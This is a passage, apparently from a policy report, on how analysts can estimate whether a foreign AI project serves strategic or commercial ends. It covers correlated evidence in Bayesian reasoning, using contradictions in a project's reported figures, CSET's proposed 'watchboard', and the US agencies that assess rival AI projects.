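An analyst who finds three signs is usually right to be more suspicious than one who finds a single sign. How much more suspicious depends on whether the signs are independent, meaning that among projects with the same purpose, those that show one sign are no more likely than the rest to show another.

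Take heavy security, missing publications and a lack of products, and suppose that each appears in 80 per cent of strategic projects and 20 per cent of commercial ones. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the signs are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios:

(4 / 196) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1.31

These odds correspond to a chance of about 57 per cent. If the signs are linked, the analyst has to ask how much each new sign adds once the earlier ones are known. Suppose that 90 per cent of the strategic projects with heavy security also publish nothing, compared with 60 per cent of the heavily guarded commercial ones. The missing publications then add a ratio of only 1.5. If the lack of products adds another 1.5, the calculation becomes:

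(4 / 196) × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.18

The chance is now about 15.5 per cent. The table shows how many of the 200 projects would be left at each step.

| Signs found | Strategic and commercial projects left, independent signs | Chance of strategic intent | Strategic and commercial projects left, linked signs | Chance of strategic intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy security | 3.2 and 39.2 | 7.5% | 3.2 and 39.2 | 7.5% |
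| Also no publications | 2.6 and 7.8 | 25% | 2.9 and 23.5 | 11% |
| Also no products | 2.0 and 1.6 | 57% | 2.6 and 14.1 | 15.5% |

An analyst who wrongly assumed that the signs were independent would conclude that the project was probably strategic, when the odds were more than five to one that it was commercial.

The linked figures are probably closer to reality, because one decision can produce all three signs. A company that believes it has a valuable new method will guard its servers, stop its researchers from publishing, and perhaps delay any product that might help rivals work out the method. A state laboratory with a military secret would do the same. Once an analyst knows that a project is trying to keep a secret, further evidence of secrecy is little help in telling whether the secret is commercial or military.

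Other signs overlap because they are partly the same observation. If a project has no customers, nearly all its chips will seem to exceed market demand. A retired general on the board may bring in both a defence contract and a stricter security policy. An analyst can check for overlap by assuming that the project is commercial and already shows one of the signs, then asking whether the next sign would be surprising. If not, that next sign should hardly change the estimate.

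Reports can overlap in the same way. If three agencies each say that a ministry controls a laboratory, but all of them got this from the same defector, the analyst has only one source.

A nervous government might raise an alarm at any one of the three signs instead of waiting for all of them. If the signs were independent, about 99 per cent of strategic projects would show at least one, but so would 49 per cent of commercial projects. A strategic project would therefore be only about twice as likely as a commercial one to raise the alarm, and a project that raised it would have a 4 per cent chance of being strategic. A long list of signs makes this worse, because almost every large project will match something on it.

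Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If each of three independent methods missed half of all covert projects, only one project in eight would escape all three. But the methods could all miss a project for the same reason, as they might at a remote military base where the staff are loyal, the power comes from the army's own plant and foreigners cannot travel.

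### Contradictions and known checklists

Two signs that each suggest a commercial project can raise suspicion when compared. For example, a company might say that 10 million people pay $20 a month for its chatbot. That would bring in $2.4 billion a year, but its accounts show annual sales of $150 million, which is what about 625,000 people would pay at full price. An analyst who only counted signs would take both the customers and the revenue as evidence of a commercial project, and would miss that the company's description of itself cannot be right.

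An analyst can learn more from this kind of contradiction than from a high count of signs. Most of the six signs have a well-known commercial explanation, so finding one more sign does little to change the assessment. But a real business's customers, sales, staff, electricity and chips have to be consistent with one another, because each depends on the others. If they aren't, the usual explanations fail or at least need more support.

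Investigators in several fields already look for such mismatches. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested the growth figures were exaggerated. They propose that customs officials similarly look for chip imports far above what a region's declared data centres need. United Nations inspectors used the same reasoning at Al Hakam. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a company's claimed activities make sense given its aims. They would be suspicious, for example, if a large AI company said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Scher would compare a company's internal records with the products it has released.

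A contradiction shows that the public account is wrong, but the real explanation may still be commercial. The chatbot company might be counting free trials as customers, selling at a steep discount through partners or lying to investors. The analyst should therefore ask who gains from the false figure. A start-up trying to raise money has an obvious reason to exaggerate its customer numbers. The exaggeration is harder to explain if the company's only funder is a state bank that already has the real accounts.

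Contradictory signs can also weaken a suspicion of strategic intent. A secret military laboratory is unlikely to seek foreign shareholders, open its books to auditors and sue its own defence ministry. If a company does all three, an analyst who has found guards and missing publications there should look again for a business explanation.

Counting signs is especially risky when the state being assessed knows which signs analysts count. If it knows that products, ordinary fences and a lack of military officers reassure foreign analysts, it has a reason to arrange all three, and the analysts would then give its project a low score.

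A false story becomes harder to maintain as more unrelated people hold evidence about it. Chip suppliers, power companies, customers and tax offices keep their own records, and the project's account has to agree with all of them. Baker and colleagues similarly say that a company can forge documents for a financial audit, but that this is harder if its employees can report the forgery. Analysts can also vary their questions so that the project's owners cannot predict which facts will be compared.

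### CSET's watchboard

Contradictions are easier to notice if someone keeps records for years. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a "watchboard" that would keep such records on Chinese work on general AI, using only public sources. It would warn American officials of important advances and protect them from exaggerated fears, such as the fear around 1960 that the Soviet Union led in missiles.

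The system starts with a database of researchers, institutions and the links between them. Software regularly searches this database, collections of academic papers, the news and the wider internet for a list of Chinese and English terms. It sends possible matches to analysts who read Chinese. Hannas and colleagues also drew up about 30 general indicators, including larger budgets, suspicious purchases, new buildings, "black" AI programmes and the disappearance of important researchers.

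They described one success and one failure. A worldwide survey had dropped Xiamen University from its list of places working on general AI after an earlier project there ended. In 2021, they found a new AI institute at the university, recent papers on general AI and joint research with China's largest technology companies. They did not find a major programme, but concluded that the university was probably returning to the field.

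Researchers compiling a list of Chinese research grants in 2020 were slow to notice a growing centre of AI research in Wuhan. They found a grant of about $10.2 million to a professor in the city, while the average grant on the list was less than $120,000. They left it out of their totals as an outlier, along with another of $2.8 million, but later thought they should have asked why the grants were so large.

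That is a good argument for investigating anomalies, but hindsight makes the grants look more significant than they were. The money was for brain research and is only loosely connected to the city's later AI projects. A fair test of the method would also count the unusual grants that led to nothing significant.

The watchboard was designed to measure progress rather than purpose, and many of its indicators, such as better algorithms and new seminars, would appear in any active research field. It could still help an analyst judge purpose by showing when a company's customers, staff and funding stopped matching what it said publicly about itself. Publishing the indicators let other experts suggest improvements, but it also let the Chinese government see what analysts were looking for.

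Hannas and colleagues thought a team of about eleven people could run the system. Finding an institution to host it was harder, because they considered no American intelligence agency suitable and saw no political will to create a new one.

### American bodies that assess rival projects

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* gives several American agencies part of the job. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists three that help assess what foreign frontier AI projects mean for national security: the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. *Total Policy Actions*, an itemised list of the plan's tasks, includes collecting intelligence on those projects.

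CAISI is also meant to look for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence in rivals' AI systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These tests could show that a model is dangerous to use, but they would seldom show why its developer built it, since a careless company and a hostile state can both release a model with a serious flaw.

AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its reported tasks are mostly domestic, although Clayton's position might suggest that it will assess foreign projects. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to finance, energy, transport and water supplies, and the question of whether AI laboratories should have to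 report security breaches. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do.

These tasks do not include judging what a rival's project is for. Clayton could ask the intelligence agencies to do it, since he oversees them, but his two roles may conflict. The task force exists to keep the United States ahead, and he has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials with that goal may see any fast-moving foreign company as a strategic threat, so analysts would need enough independence to tell them when the company is probably just a competitor.
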